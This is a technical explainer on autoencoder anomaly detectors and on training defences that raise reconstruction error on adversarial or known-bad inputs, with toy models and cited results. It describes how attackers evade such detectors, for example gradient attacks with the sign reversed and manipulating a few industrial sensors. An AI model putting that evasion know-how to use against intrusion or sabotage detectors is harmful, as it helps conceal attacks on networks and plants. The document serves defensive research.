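# Defences that raise an autoencoder's reconstruction error on adversarial inputs, and what they assume about the attack

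## How an autoencoder detects anomalies and how an attacker hides from it

An autoencoder is a neural network that compresses an input and then reconstructs it from the compressed version. To detect anomalies, engineers train the network on normal data only, then flag new inputs that it reconstructs poorly as possible anomalies. They use such detectors to find intrusions in computer networks, tampered sensor readings in water plants and defective parts on production lines. Training requires no examples of anomalies, which matters in security because the next attack may not resemble earlier ones.

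The detector relies only on reconstruction error, the difference between an input and the autoencoder's reconstruction of it. An attacker who can adjust an anomaly until this error is low enough can evade detection. One family of defences tries to make the autoencoder reconstruct manipulated inputs badly, usually through error-maximising training, which lowers the error on normal data and raises it on samples labelled as bad. Whether this works depends heavily on what the defender assumed about the attack.

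### Reconstruction error as an alarm

The network has two halves. The encoder E turns an input x, a list of numbers, into a shorter list, the latent code. The decoder D turns the latent code back into a list of the original length. The reconstruction error is the distance between what went in and what came out:

err(x) = ||x − D(E(x))||

The double bars stand for Euclidean length, which here is the square root of the sum of the squared differences in each feature. Many papers use the mean of the squared differences instead. This ranks inputs in the same order, so the choice hardly matters as long as the threshold changes with it.

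Training adjusts the encoder and decoder until the average error on normal data is small. The system then flags x if err(x) is above a threshold τ, which is often set from the errors on normal data. *Detecting Adversarial Evasion Attacks Against Autoencoder-Based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (Bunzel and Siwakoti, 2026) uses a detector with τ at the 95th percentile of the errors on benign traffic, so it flags roughly one normal sample in twenty. Some other methods of setting τ need examples of attacks.

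A latent code that is too long may let the network memorise its input, and one that is too short loses essential information, according to *Scalable, Explainable and Provably Robust Anomaly Detection with One-Step Flow Matching* (2025). In *Enhancing Adversarial Robustness of Anomaly Detection-Based IDS in OT Environments*, Flatscher, Stojanović and Özdenizci (2024) attack and try to harden a detector whose latent code compresses 51 features of a simulated water network into 18 numbers.

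### Why anomalies should reconstruct badly, and when they don't

A network that has to compress 51 features into 18 numbers cannot store them separately, so it relies on regularities, such as a tank's level dropping while a certain pump is running. An attack on the plant breaks some of those regularities. The latent code cannot represent the change, so the decoder returns something closer to normal operation and the reconstruction error jumps. *OOD-RL-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for detecting unfamiliar inputs in reinforcement learning, cites work by Sakurada and Yairi in 2014 as early evidence for this premise. It also warns that expressive autoencoders can sometimes reconstruct unfamiliar inputs with low error.

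An anomaly can have a low reconstruction error because training only lowers the autoencoder's error on normal data and does nothing to raise it elsewhere. *Wasserstein normalized autoencoder for anomaly detection* (CMS Collaboration, 2025) calls this failure outlier reconstruction. The region of low error covers the normal data but can extend well beyond it, and any anomaly in that extra region passes for normal.

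Bouman and Heskes (2025) prove in *Autoencoders for Anomaly Detection Are Unreliable* that, in the simplest case, points arbitrarily far from the training data can be reconstructed perfectly. Their proof starts with principal component analysis, a classical method that finds the flat subspace along which the data vary most and reconstructs each point by projecting it onto that subspace. A point already in the subspace projects onto itself, so its error is zero. The subspace is unbounded, but the training data occupy only a limited region of it, so it contains points as far from the data as one likes, all with zero error. An autoencoder with only linear layers learns the same subspace when trained to its optimum, so the proof applies to it too.

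Practical autoencoders are non-linear, and the evidence about them is mostly experimental. The most common non-linearity, the ReLU, leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. Bouman and Heskes reason that no more units switch on or off beyond the edge of the data, so the network behaves like a linear one there. On small two-dimensional datasets, they find areas of near-perfect reconstruction outside the data. Sigmoid units, which flatten out for large inputs, work better far from the data but can produce a strip of low error between two clusters.

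They then trained an autoencoder with a two-number latent code on the handwritten digits 4, 5 and 7 from the MNIST dataset, and searched the latent space for codes that decoded to images unlike the training digits but with low reconstruction error. One code far from those of the training digits decoded to a shape that looked like none of the three. Its error was 0.014, while the best-reconstructed training image had an error of 8.47. (Pixels run from 0 to 1, so these figures cannot be plain averages over pixels, but they can still be compared.) With the digits 0 and 1 as normal data, the search found a blend of the two with an error of 0.022, while the lowest error on a training image was 1.61. Whether these low-error regions appeared depended on the random seed and the choice of digits, and they sometimes vanished after one pass through the training data and came back after the next.

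A person looking for such points can find them, but an ordinary anomaly may also land on one. To measure how well the 4-5-7 detector handles ordinary anomalies, Yamaç, Mustu and colleagues (2026) rebuilt it in *When Does Unsupervised Learning Succeed or Fail?* and tested it on real digits, treating the other seven as anomalies. Its AUROC, the chance that a random anomaly gets a higher error than a random normal input, was 86.6%, where 50% is guessing. That is respectable, but some anomalies still got lower errors than some normal digits. In a model with a longer latent code, 8s gave large errors and 1s gave small ones. The paper offers a geometric explanation. If the normal data lie on two lines through the origin, a linear network that reconstructs both lines must also reconstruct the whole plane they span, including points on neither line. On this account, a 1 lies among the mixtures of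 4, 5 and 7.

The CMS autoencoder did worse. Physicists trained it on simulated jets (sprays of particles) from top-quark events and used it to pick out hypothetical jets that contain dark matter, but its AUROC was close to 50%. Shrinking the latent code one step at a time from six numbers to two didn't change the result. In the MNIST experiment, lengthening the code from two to nine numbers raised the AUROC to 89.3%, so neither shrinking nor lengthening the code reliably helps. The CMS score improved early in training, then fell as the network kept getting better at reconstructing normal jets, which was all it was trained to do.

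All of this happens with no attacker present.

### Two things called an adversarial sample

The literature uses "adversarial sample" for two rather different situations, and it is easy to slide from one to the other.

In an evasion attack on the autoencoder, the attacker starts with an anomaly, such as malicious traffic or sensor readings that would reveal sabotage, and alters it so that its reconstruction error falls below the threshold. *Robustness of Autoencoders for Anomaly Detection Under Adversarial Impact* (Goodge, Hooi and colleagues, 2020) studies this case on data from a physical testbed, where the adversary tries to disguise attack periods as normal operation.

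In the other setting, the target is a classifier. The attacker slightly perturbs an ordinary input, such as a photograph, so that the classifier gives the wrong label. The defender trains an autoencoder on clean inputs, hoping that it will reconstruct the perturbed one badly. MagNet, as described in *Classification Auto-Encoder based Detector against Diverse Data Poisoning Attacks* (2021), works this way and also compares the classifier's outputs on the input and on its reconstruction. An attacker who doesn't take the autoencoder into account has no reason to keep the reconstruction error low. *Adversarial Examples Detection and Analysis with Layer-wise Autoencoders* (2020) reports that such samples move away from the normal data as the perturbation grows. Small perturbations are harder to detect. According to *Nowhere to Hide* (2022), only heavily perturbed inputs should produce a large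 error. For slightly perturbed inputs, its defence relies on the autoencoder to filter out the perturbation, much as it would filter noise.

Raising the reconstruction error on adversarial samples is harder when the autoencoder itself is the target, because the attacker is trying to lower that error. When the autoencoder instead guards a classifier, the attacker does this only if they optimise against the autoencoder as well as the classifier.

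### The attacker's problem

Write x for the anomaly and δ for the change the attacker makes to it. The attacker wants to

minimise err(x + δ), subject to size(δ) ≤ ε

and succeeds once err(x + δ) is no longer above τ. The limit ε is the perturbation budget. Erba, Taormina and colleagues (2019), in *Constrained Concealment Attacks against Reconstruction-based Anomaly Detectors in Industrial Control Systems*, set up essentially this problem for water distribution systems, with the mean squared error as the quantity to minimise.

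Papers measure the size of a change to the input in different ways. The L∞ norm is the largest change to any single feature. The L2 norm is the Euclidean length of the whole change. The L0 norm counts how many features the attacker changes, which suits an intruder who controls a few sensors and can report any values from them. On one dataset, Erba and colleagues cut the detector's hit rate from 68% to 12% by manipulating 4 of 82 sensors. Replaying old normal readings, a cruder way to hide, raised more alarms unless the attacker controlled at least 95% of the features, because the replayed readings were inconsistent with those from the untouched sensors.

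Without the budget, an attacker could replace the anomaly with a normal sample and get an error near zero, but that sample would no longer carry out the attack. *A Methodology for Evaluating the Robustness of Anomaly Detectors to Adversarial Attacks* notes that a small change to denial-of-service traffic may hide it while leaving it harmful, but too large a change may make it harmless. Some researchers look for the smallest change that brings the anomaly's error below the threshold, instead of fixing a budget in advance. Flatscher and colleagues call the average L2 length of that change the hardness of evasion.

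Two algorithms do most of the work in this literature. The Fast Gradient Sign Method (FGSM) computes the gradient of a loss with respect to the input, which tells the attacker, for each feature, whether nudging it up would raise or lower the loss. It then moves every feature by ε in the direction that raises it:

x_adv = x + ε · sign(∇J(x))

Projected gradient descent (PGD) repeats this with smaller steps, recomputing the gradient each time and moving the result back into the allowed set whenever it falls outside. It takes more computation and usually finds better attacks.

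Both methods come from attacks on classifiers. There J measures how wrong the classifier is, and the attacker wants it high. To hide an anomaly from an autoencoder the attacker wants the reconstruction error low, so the sign flips:

x_adv = x − ε · sign(∇err(x))

Flatscher and colleagues do this by multiplying the gradient by −1 and leaving the rest of PGD unchanged. An attacker can still use the plus sign on normal data to cause false alarms, and *Adversarially Robust One-class Novelty Detection* (2021) considers an attacker who hides anomalies and causes false alarms at the same time. Bunzel and Siwakoti define the anomaly score as minus the error, so their attacker raises the score. The FGSM formula they print keeps its plus sign, so it conceals an attack only if the loss in it is that negated error.

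Flatscher and colleagues ran 10,000 PGD steps with no cap on the size of the change. They got about 77% of the attack samples in their water-network test set past the original detector when they could alter all 51 features, and 39% when they could alter only one. The 39% figure probably overstates the attack's success. The average change needed with one feature was about five billionths, which suggests that the detector was already missing most of those samples before they were altered.

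An attacker must also keep the reconstruction error low after turning the altered input back into real traffic. The attack that Bunzel and Siwakoti examine turns 235 network packets into a 235-by-235 image and alters only the columns that encode the time between packets. When they saved the altered traffic as a packet file and read it back, the reconstruction errors returned almost to the levels of the original malicious traffic. Timestamps must be whole microseconds and must run forwards, and the rounding undid much of the perturbation.

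### What the attacker knows, and how researchers keep score

An attacker needs a model to compute a gradient. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, defines a white-box attacker as one with full knowledge of the system, including its training data and architecture. A black-box attacker knows little or nothing about the system but may be able to send it inputs and observe the outputs. A grey-box attacker's knowledge falls in between. NIST classes adaptive attacks, which are designed with knowledge of the defence, as white-box.

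Papers define grey-box and black-box attackers differently. In *Assessing the Resilience of Automotive Intrusion Detection Systems to Adversarial Manipulation* (Longari, Cerracchio and colleagues, 2025), the grey-box attacker has the full training data but doesn't know the detector's architecture, while the black-box attacker has only data from a similar vehicle. Both train a substitute model, attack it, and hope the attack transfers to the real detector. Bunzel and Siwakoti's grey-box attacker knows the model type and input features and collects benign traffic independently, which is closer to the automotive paper's black-box case than its grey-box one. Erba and colleagues don't let their black-box attacker query the detector, since each query risks an alarm. That attacker trains their own autoencoder to turn anomalous readings into normal-looking ones.

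Knowledge clearly helps the attacker, though more of it doesn't always make the attack stronger. In the car experiments, white-box attacks degraded the detectors' performance by up to 60% on the harder dataset, grey-box attacks by up to 39% and black-box attacks by up to 43%. In some runs with limited knowledge, the perturbation led the detector to catch more of the attack than before.

Those figures are based on the detection rate, the share of anomalies that the detector flags (also called recall or the true positive rate). The false alarm rate is the share of normal inputs that it flags. An evasion attack does not alter normal traffic, so at a fixed threshold it changes the detection rate but not the false alarm rate.

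AUROC doesn't depend on the threshold, which makes it useful for comparing models but a poor guide to how a deployed detector will perform. Suppose 60% of anomalies have errors above every normal input's, and the other 40% have errors at the 90th percentile of normal errors. The AUROC is 96%, but a detector with its threshold at the 95th percentile misses 40% of the anomalies.

### A toy model

Three features are enough to work through most of this by hand. Let normal data lie on the first axis, so that a normal input has the form (x1, 0, 0), and let the autoencoder return

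D(E(x)) = (x1, k2·x2, k3·x3)

The coefficients k2 and k3 set how much of a departure from the axis the decoder reproduces. At 1 it copies the departure in full, and at 0 it erases it. The error is

err(x) = √( ((1 − k2)·x2)² + ((1 − k3)·x3)² )

Every normal input has error 0 whatever the values of k2 and k3, so training on normal data alone does not favour any particular values. In this example, both are 0.8 and the threshold is 1.

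The autoencoder reconstructs the anomaly (0, 3, 0) as (0, 2.4, 0). The error is 0.6, so the detector misses the anomaly even without an attack. It misses every anomaly within a distance of 5 from the axis, because the reconstruction error is only a fifth of that distance.

If k2 is set to 0 and k3 is unchanged, the autoencoder reconstructs the same anomaly as (0, 0, 0), with an error of 3, well above the threshold. To hide it, an attacker has to reduce x2 to 1, a move of length 2. Changing the other coordinates doesn't help, because x1 does not affect the error and any change to x3 increases it. FGSM finds the right move in one step. The gradient at (0, 3, 0) points along the second axis, so with the sign reversed and a budget of 2, the attack reaches (0, 1, 0), whose error of exactly 1 is not above the threshold. The attack fails with any budget below 2. With the sign used to attack a classifier,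 it would instead reach (0, 5, 0) and make the anomaly easier to detect.

The model makes two simplifying assumptions, one that favours the defender and one that does not. When k2 and k3 are above zero, the latent code must carry all three coordinates, so the model has no real bottleneck and represents an autoencoder with spare capacity. The model also treats the whole first axis as normal. If real normal data filled only the part from −1 to 1, the point (1000, 0, 0) would be an anomaly of the kind Bouman and Heskes construct, but its error would still be 0 for any k2 and k3.

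## Training the decoder to reconstruct known bad samples badly

Training on normal data alone left k2 and k3 in the toy model free to take any value. An obvious remedy is to collect some anomalies and train the network to get them wrong. With N for the normal training samples and B for the samples marked as bad, error-maximising training minimises

mean of err(x) over N − λ · mean of err(x) over B

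The weight λ sets how much the bad samples count. When λ is zero, the network is an ordinary autoencoder. *Limiting the Reconstruction Capability of Generative Neural Network Using Negative Learning* (Munawar, Vinayavekhin and De Magistris, 2017) proposed this kind of training, with real or artificial anomalies as the bad samples. A defender can put adversarial samples in B instead without changing the formula.

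The gradient changes both the encoder and the decoder, so the encoder can learn to drop the features that make an input unusual, or the decoder can learn to turn them into something else.

### Why the second term can wreck training

Reconstruction error can't fall below zero, but it has no upper limit if the decoder can output any number. The first term of the objective therefore has a minimum, while the second can decrease without limit. Squaring the errors makes this worse because the slope of a squared error grows with the error, so training pushes hardest on the samples that the network already reconstructs worst.

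A variant of the toy model shows what happens to the normal data. Suppose a single coefficient k controls both the first and the second coordinate, and training uses one normal input, (1, 0, 0), and one bad one, (0, 3, 0). Their errors are |1 − k| and 3|1 − k|, so the objective is

(1 − 3λ) · |1 − k|

If λ is below 1/3, the best choice is k = 1, where the network reconstructs both inputs perfectly, so training on the bad sample has not helped. If λ is above 1/3, the objective falls without limit as k moves away from 1, and the errors on both the normal input and the bad sample grow. The score then measures only how large an input is, so a normal input of (5, 0, 0) gets a higher error than the anomaly.

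Yamanaka, Iwata and colleagues (2019), in *Autoencoding Binary Classifiers for Supervised Anomaly Detection*, saw this on a set of two-dimensional points. As training went on, the network stopped reconstructing the normal points, because it could lower the objective more by raising the error on the anomalies. *Deep Semi-Supervised Anomaly Detection* (2019) describes a similar failure in Deep SAD, a detector that has no decoder at scoring time. Deep SAD maps each input to a point and scores it by that point's distance from a fixed centre. Optimisation diverged when the loss on labelled anomalies was minus the squared distance.

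Engineers who correct a detector after deployment can run into the same problem. *A Survey on Machine Unlearning* (2024) describes a method by Du and colleagues that removes the influence of samples the detector got wrong, including anomalies it missed. The method works on autoencoders and other models. Another survey, *Machine Unlearning* (2024), mentions work on lifelong anomaly detection that tried to limit the exploding loss and sharp drop in accuracy caused by unlearning.

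In some decoders, the last layer restricts every output to the range from 0 to 1, so no pixel can be off by more than 1 and the error can't grow without limit. Training may still make the network worse at reconstructing normal data as it pushes the error on known bad samples toward the maximum.

### Taking turns

Munawar and colleagues alternate between the two goals. They train the network with one full pass of gradient descent over the normal data to reduce the error, then one or more passes of gradient ascent over the bad samples to increase it. Both steps update the same weights, and the cycle repeats. The number of ascent passes serves the same purpose as λ. With 1,000 bad images and about 50,000 normal ones, they ran five ascent passes for each descent pass.

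Training on normal data again repairs some of the damage done by the gradient ascent steps, but nothing in the procedure limits how far those steps can go, so the balance between the two matters. In one experiment, the researchers adjusted this balance by monitoring the AUROC. That requires labelled anomalies, which a defender doesn't have for an attack that nobody has recorded.

The balance is also hard to carry over to other data. Angiulli, Fassetti and Ferragina (2023), in *Reconstruction Error-based Anomaly Detection with Few Outlying Examples*, ran negative learning on 22 small tabular datasets to compare it with their own method. It beat a plain autoencoder on 12, tied on two and lost on eight. Some losses were large, with AUROC falling from 91.0% to 53.7% on ionosphere readings and from 80.2% to 44.4% on a letter-recognition dataset. The researchers drew the training and test anomalies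 at random from the same pool, so a change in the kind of anomaly doesn't explain these failures.

### Stopping at a margin

A simpler safeguard is to stop pushing once the error is large enough. With a margin m, the loss on a bad sample becomes

max(0, m − err(x))

As soon as err(x) reaches m, both the loss and its slope are zero, and the sample has no further effect on training.

Yamaç and colleagues use a margin that adapts to each sample. They perturb a normal input by a distance δ and penalise the network if its output lies closer than αδ to the perturbed version. Another term pulls the output towards the clean original. The two terms don't conflict when α is at most 1, because an output identical to the original is δ away from the perturbed input. They prove a lower bound on the error, but it holds only around the perturbations sampled during training.

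Increasing the margin stopped helping once α reached 2 or 3. Most training samples never reached the margin at that point, so raising it further left the gradient unchanged. A margin the network can't reach pushes the output as steadily as the plain objective does, although here the pull towards the clean original still keeps the output in place.

*Deep Semi-Supervised Anomaly Detection* reports that a margin loss was hard to optimise and performed worse than the loss the paper uses, which is the inverse of an anomaly's squared distance from the centre. This loss falls towards zero as the anomaly moves away from the centre.

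### Treating the error as a probability

Yamanaka and colleagues turn the autoencoder into a classifier, which they call an Autoencoding Binary Classifier (ABC). Write L for err(x). They define the probability that x is normal as exp(−L), which is 1 for a perfect reconstruction and approaches 0 as the error grows. The probability that x is an anomaly is then 1 − exp(−L). Training maximises the probability of the correct labels, which is the same as minimising minus its logarithm:

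normal sample: −log(exp(−L)) = L

anomaly: −log(1 − exp(−L))

A normal sample contributes its ordinary reconstruction error, so without any anomalies the method reduces to a plain autoencoder. For an anomaly, the chain rule gives the slope of the loss with respect to L:

−exp(−L) / (1 − exp(−L)) = −1 / (exp(L) − 1)

For an anomaly, the slope is about −9.5 at L = 0.1, −0.58 at L = 1 and −0.007 at L = 5, compared with a constant 1 for a normal sample. An anomaly that the network reconstructs almost perfectly therefore affects the weight update more than nine times as strongly as a normal sample with the same error, while one that it reconstructs badly has almost no effect. The two kinds of sample have equally strong effects at L = log 2, about 0.69, where the model gives the input an even chance of being normal.

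The paper attributes the method's stability to a loss that is bounded above and below. In fact, the anomaly loss has no upper bound, since it goes to infinity as L approaches 0. The stability comes from the lower bound of zero, which stops the loss from decreasing without limit as the error grows.

Lee, Astrid and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Visual Anomaly detection with Negative Learning*, tried another bounded loss, exp(−L²). It also fades for large errors, but it treats small ones very differently:

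| Loss on a bad sample | Slope at L = 0.1 | Slope at L = 1 | Slope at L = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain, −L | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| Plain with squared error, −L² | −0.2 | −2 | −10 |
| Margin of 2, max(0, 2 − L) | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| Lee and colleagues, exp(−L²) | −0.20 | −0.74 | almost 0 |
| ABC, −log(1 − exp(−L)) | −9.5 | −0.58 | −0.007 |

The left-hand column matters most for evasion, because successful evasion produces samples with low reconstruction errors. The ABC loss acts most strongly on these samples, whereas exp(−L²) has almost no effect on them.

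The ABC loss depends on the units of the error, so rescaling the error would change which samples count as badly reconstructed. If each pixel of a 784-pixel image is off by 0.2, the Euclidean error is 0.2 · √784 = 5.6. The slope of the loss there is only −0.004, so training would barely increase this image's error, even if the normal images had errors of 5.

The bound didn't always matter. On images from a surveillance camera, Lee and colleagues got an average AUROC of 89.2% with their bounded loss and 89.0% with the plain one. The difference may be so small because their decoder's final layer keeps every output between −1 and 1, which already limits the error.

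### Giving the network a different target

Angiulli and colleagues avoid maximising anything. For each anomaly they choose a substitute target F(x) and train the network to output that instead of x. The loss on an anomaly is

λ · ||F(x) − D(E(x))||²

which is zero when the output matches the target. With features scaled to run from 0 to 1, their default is F(x) = 1 − x. For an image, this is the photographic negative.

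A network with bounded outputs may produce much the same result on its own, because the error is largest when white pixels are reconstructed as black and black pixels as white. When Lee and colleagues trained a network with the plain objective on handwritten digits, it reconstructed the anomalous digits as negatives.

Under the default target, a mid-grey feature of 0.5 has the target 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, so the network learns to reconstruct it correctly. To test the effect of this, Angiulli and colleagues squeezed all the pixels of an image set into the range from 0.4 to 0.6. The default reached an AUROC of 97.7%, slightly below the 98.8% reached by a target that moves every pixel by exactly one half. On ordinary images, the default scored best more often than the alternatives did.

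### The toy model, second step

In the original toy detector, k2 and k3 are both 0.8 and the threshold is 1. Suppose all the bad samples lie on the second axis, like (0, 3, 0). Their error depends only on k2, so training changes only k2. Under the plain objective, k2 would fall without limit, because normal inputs are zero on that axis and k2 doesn't affect their error. With a margin of 4.5 for (0, 3, 0), k2 stops at −0.5.

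The decoder now returns (0, −1.5, 0) for this anomaly, and the error has gone up from 0.6 to 4.5. The anomaly (0, 0, 3) is just as far from the normal data, but its error is still 0.6 and the detector still misses it.

The higher error gives less protection than it seems to. With k2 at 0, the anomaly (0, 3, 0) had an error of 3 and the attacker had to move it by 2 to hide it. With k2 at −0.5, the attacker has to bring x2 down to 2/3, a move of about 2.33. Lowering k2 to −9 would raise the error to 30 but lengthen the required move only to 2.9. The attacker never needs a move longer than 3, whatever the value of k2, because a move of 3 turns the anomaly into a normal input. The gap in reconstruction error has no such limit, so a wide gap is a poor measure of robustness.

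Real networks use the same weights for every input, rather than a separate coefficient for each direction, so training on one kind of anomaly also changes the error on others. Experiments are needed to determine whether that error rises or falls.

### Results on familiar anomalies

Error-maximising training usually works well on the kind of anomaly used in training. Munawar and colleagues trained a network on patches of Japanese highway. Their anomalies were 500 photographs of unrelated objects and animals, split between training and testing. A plain autoencoder had an AUROC of about 87.5%, and negative learning, their form of error-maximising training, raised it to about 96%.

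For their surveillance test, Lee and colleagues recorded the entrance of a building and hired actors to fall, run or gather there. They cropped the people from the footage, which gave 55,247 normal images and 3,569 abnormal ones. Over eight training runs, the average AUROC rose from 76% to 89%. The test scenes didn't appear in training, although they came from the same two hours of acting. On handwritten digits, with one digit as the anomaly in both training and testing, the average AUROC rose from 49% to 99%.

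The substitute target can work with only a few labelled anomalies. Angiulli and colleagues trained on 8s as the normal digit, plus 100 anomalies drawn from the digits 1, 3, 5 and 9. The plain autoencoder gave 1s lower errors than most 8s, for an AUROC of 27.8%. The substitute target raised the AUROC to 98.5%. Of the 22 tabular datasets where negative learning had mixed results, the substitute target beat the plain autoencoder on 18, tied on one and lost on three.

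### Results on new kinds of anomaly

Yamanaka and colleagues designed their experiments to separate familiar anomalies from new ones. On MNIST, the odd digits were normal, 0, 2, 6 and 8 were the known anomalies, and 4 appeared only in testing. KDD'99 is a set of network connections. There the known anomaly was Neptune, a flood of connection requests, and the new ones were attempts to gain access from a remote machine. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, cars were normal, trucks were known and dogs were new. The table gives the average AUROC over five runs, in per cent:

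| Test anomalies | Plain autoencoder | Plain error-maximising objective | ABC | Ordinary neural classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, known | 96.8 | 97.2 | 99.8 | 99.8 |
| MNIST, new | 89.2 | 63.0 | 83.5 | 75.8 |
| KDD'99, known | 99.8 | 99.9 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| KDD'99, new | 84.1 | 78.1 | 88.4 | 62.4 |
| CIFAR-10, known | 53.4 | 65.8 | 84.7 | 78.0 |
| CIFAR-10, new | 46.5 | 62.4 | 79.3 | 61.3 |

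On MNIST, both forms of error-maximising training made the detector worse at spotting the new digit, and the plain objective did far more harm. On KDD'99, ABC scored 4.3 points higher than the plain autoencoder, but that gap is barely larger than the autoencoder's standard deviation of 4.1. The only clear gain was on CIFAR-10, where the plain autoencoder did no better than guessing. These networks also trained on far more anomalies than most defenders have, with nearly 14,000 on MNIST against about 18,000 normal images.

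Researchers keep the autoencoder because a classifier can fail on anomalies unlike those it trained on. In a two-dimensional dataset from the same paper, the normal points lay between the known anomalies and the new ones. The classifier's AUROC on the new anomalies was 0%, meaning it rated every one of them more normal than every normal point. ABC and the plain autoencoder both scored 100%. *Reimagining Anomalies* (2024) found a milder version of this failure in image detectors. A classifier trained against a broad set of unrelated images reached 98%, while one trained on a subset of the real anomalies reached 75%.

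The substitute target did better with digits left out of training. When 8 was normal, the AUROC rose for all five of them. The gain was more than six points for the 7s, which the autoencoder mostly reconstructed as negative images, and less than one for the 0s and 2s, where the plain autoencoder had left little room for improvement. In a larger set of trials, Angiulli and colleagues trained with only eight labelled anomalies from a single class, then tested on all nine anomalous classes. Their method beat the plain autoencoder in 91% of comparisons on MNIST and in nearly all of them on Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothing) and CIFAR-10. Negative learning beat it in 49%, 83% and 74% of comparisons, respectively.

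A second experiment shows roughly how much worse the detector performs on new classes. With the digits 0 to 5 as normal and 6 and 7 as known anomalies, the AUROC was 98% on 6s and 7s. Adding 8s and 9s to the test lowered it to 92%. Since the four digits are about equally common, the AUROC on 8s and 9s alone must have been around 86%.

Munawar and colleagues offer weaker evidence for transfer. They used 3s and 5s as their bad samples and then showed the network random shapes, which it failed to reproduce. They take this as proof that a defender needn't know what every anomaly looks like, but they show only pictures and report no detection rates. They also warn that the method needs fairly uniform normal data. They would not expect it to work with the roles reversed, so that varied photographs were normal and road surface was the anomaly.

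The largest gain on unfamiliar inputs comes from Yamaç and colleagues, whose bad samples were deliberately damaged copies of clean photographs. They trained on artificial blur, sensor noise, resampling and compression, and tested mostly on other kinds of damage, such as rain, underwater haze and the motion blur of real video. The average AUROC over 16 settings rose from 50.4% to 92.9%. However, the typical error on clean photographs also became roughly ten times as large, which would raise any threshold set from normal errors. On MNIST, where the anomalies were other digits, adding the margin term to the same network raised the AUROC only from 89.3% to 89.7%.

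In *Understanding the Effect of Bias in Deep Anomaly Detection*, Ye, Chen and Zheng (2021) examined how similarity affects whether the training carries over to other anomalies. They trained detectors with a single class of labelled anomalies and measured the detection rate on the other classes at a fixed false alarm rate. With tops as the normal clothing and shirts as the known anomaly, detection improved for pullovers, which resemble shirts. For classes unlike shirts, such as boots, it stayed about the same or fell significantly. On a dataset of radio-spectrum misuse, detection of the known type and a close relative rose from almost zero to over 93%, while detection of two other types fell by more than 50 percentage points. When the known anomaly was very different from the normal data, such as sneakers against tops, detection rose for classes similar to the known anomaly and hardly changed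 for the rest.

These figures are for Deep SAD and its version without labelled anomalies. Ye and colleagues report similar trends for all six detectors they tested, including a plain autoencoder and ABC. If the pattern holds for adversarial samples, training on bad samples from evasion attacks could weaken the detector against other kinds of attack. An attacker tries to make an anomaly pass for normal, so these samples probably resemble the shirts more than the sneakers.

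### Reversing gradients without labels

Babaei, Chen and Maul (2019), in *AEGR*, also run some training steps backwards, but to solve a different problem. Their method assumes that the training data contain unlabelled anomalies, which an autoencoder learns to reconstruct along with the normal inputs. In the toy model, a few unlabelled copies of (0, 3, 0) among the normal inputs would push k2 towards 1, where the detector could no longer detect anything on the second axis.

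AEGR tries to undo this learning. During each pass through the data, it records how large a gradient each sample or small batch produces at the latent code. Anomalies tend to have large errors, so they are expected to have large gradients too. At the end of the pass, AEGR applies the largest gradient in reverse. Because the method has no labels, it can also reverse the gradient of a normal but unusual sample.

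The finished detector scores inputs by applying the Local Outlier Factor to their latent codes, rather than by reconstruction error. This standard method compares the density of points around each input with the density around its neighbours. By the paper's count, AEGR gave the best result in 17 of 22 comparisons, most of them on network attacks. Those wins came from versions that also discard training samples with high errors and, in some cases, add noisy copies of the rest. Without these additions, gradient reversal gave a higher AUROC than an ordinary autoencoder in the same pipeline in 12 of the 21 cases in the results tables, and a lower one in nine.

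Labelled anomalies also help when the training data is contaminated. Angiulli and colleagues mixed anomalies mislabelled as normal into training images of the digit 3. As the number of mislabelled anomalies rose from 0.25% to 12.5% of the number of true normal images, the plain autoencoder's AUROC fell from 94.4% to 86.4%. The AUROC of the autoencoder trained with the substitute target and 150 correctly labelled anomalies fell only from 96.8% to 95.5%.

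An evasion attack comes after training has finished, so AEGR has no example of the altered input whose gradient it could reverse.

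## Making the adversarial samples used in training

A defender who has no recordings of an attack can still train against one by changing normal inputs until they no longer count as normal. Researchers call these altered inputs pseudo-anomalies. A fixed method, such as adding blur, produces the same kind of sample throughout training. An adversarial method uses the current network to find samples that exploit its weaknesses, and finds new ones as the network changes.

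### An inner search and an outer step

Training then has two levels, and each round goes as follows:

1. Hold the autoencoder's weights fixed. For each normal input x, search for a change d such that the autoencoder reconstructs x + d well, even though x + d is not normal.
2. Hold d fixed. Update the weights so that the autoencoder still reconstructs x well but reconstructs x + d badly.
3. Start again with new inputs, because the old changes may no longer work against the updated network.

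The inner search resembles an evasion attack, except that the defender starts from a normal input x instead of an anomaly. The autoencoder already reconstructs x well, so the change that gives the lowest error may be no change at all. The search therefore needs something to move it away from x.

### A second network that makes noise

Astrid, Zaheer and colleagues (2024), in *Exploiting Autoencoder's Weakness to Generate Pseudo Anomalies*, train a second network, the generator, to carry out the inner search. It takes a normal input x and outputs noise d of the same shape. Its loss is

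||D(E(x + d)) − (x + d)||² − λ·||d||²

The first term is small when the autoencoder reproduces the noisy input, noise included. The second term lowers the loss as the noise grows. Together they lead the generator to add as much noise as the autoencoder can still reproduce.

The two networks train in turn. When it is the autoencoder's turn, it receives a noisy input with probability p and a clean one otherwise. The target is the clean input either way, so the loss on a noisy input is

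||D(E(x + d)) − x||²

The outer step therefore doesn't maximise any error.

The toy model shows how λ affects training. Let k2 and k3 both equal k, and let the noise lie off the first axis. The generator's loss is then ((1 − k)² − λ)·||d||². At k = 0.8, (1 − k)² is 0.04, so with λ = 0.1 more noise always lowers the loss. Training on that noise lowers k. Once k falls below about 0.68, (1 − k)² exceeds 0.1 and the generator minimises its loss by adding no noise, which leaves the autoencoder no noise to train on. At that point the anomaly (0, 3, 0) has an error of about 0.95, still just under the threshold of 1. With λ = 1, the noise disappears only after the autoencoder has learned to remove it completely, and with λ above 1, more noise lowers the loss even then. A real generator can switch to other patterns of noise, so training does not necessarily stall in this way.

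Astrid and colleagues set λ to 0.1 for video, 1 for network connections and 10 for photographs. At 10, adding noise improves the generator's objective even if the autoencoder removes all of it, so training does little to steer the generator towards noise that the autoencoder fails to remove. Heavy distortion suited the photographs, where the anomalies are entirely different objects, but too large a λ worsened results on video and network data. The method sets no perturbation budget. On video and photographs, the only hard limit is the valid range of pixel values, so a black pixel can turn white.

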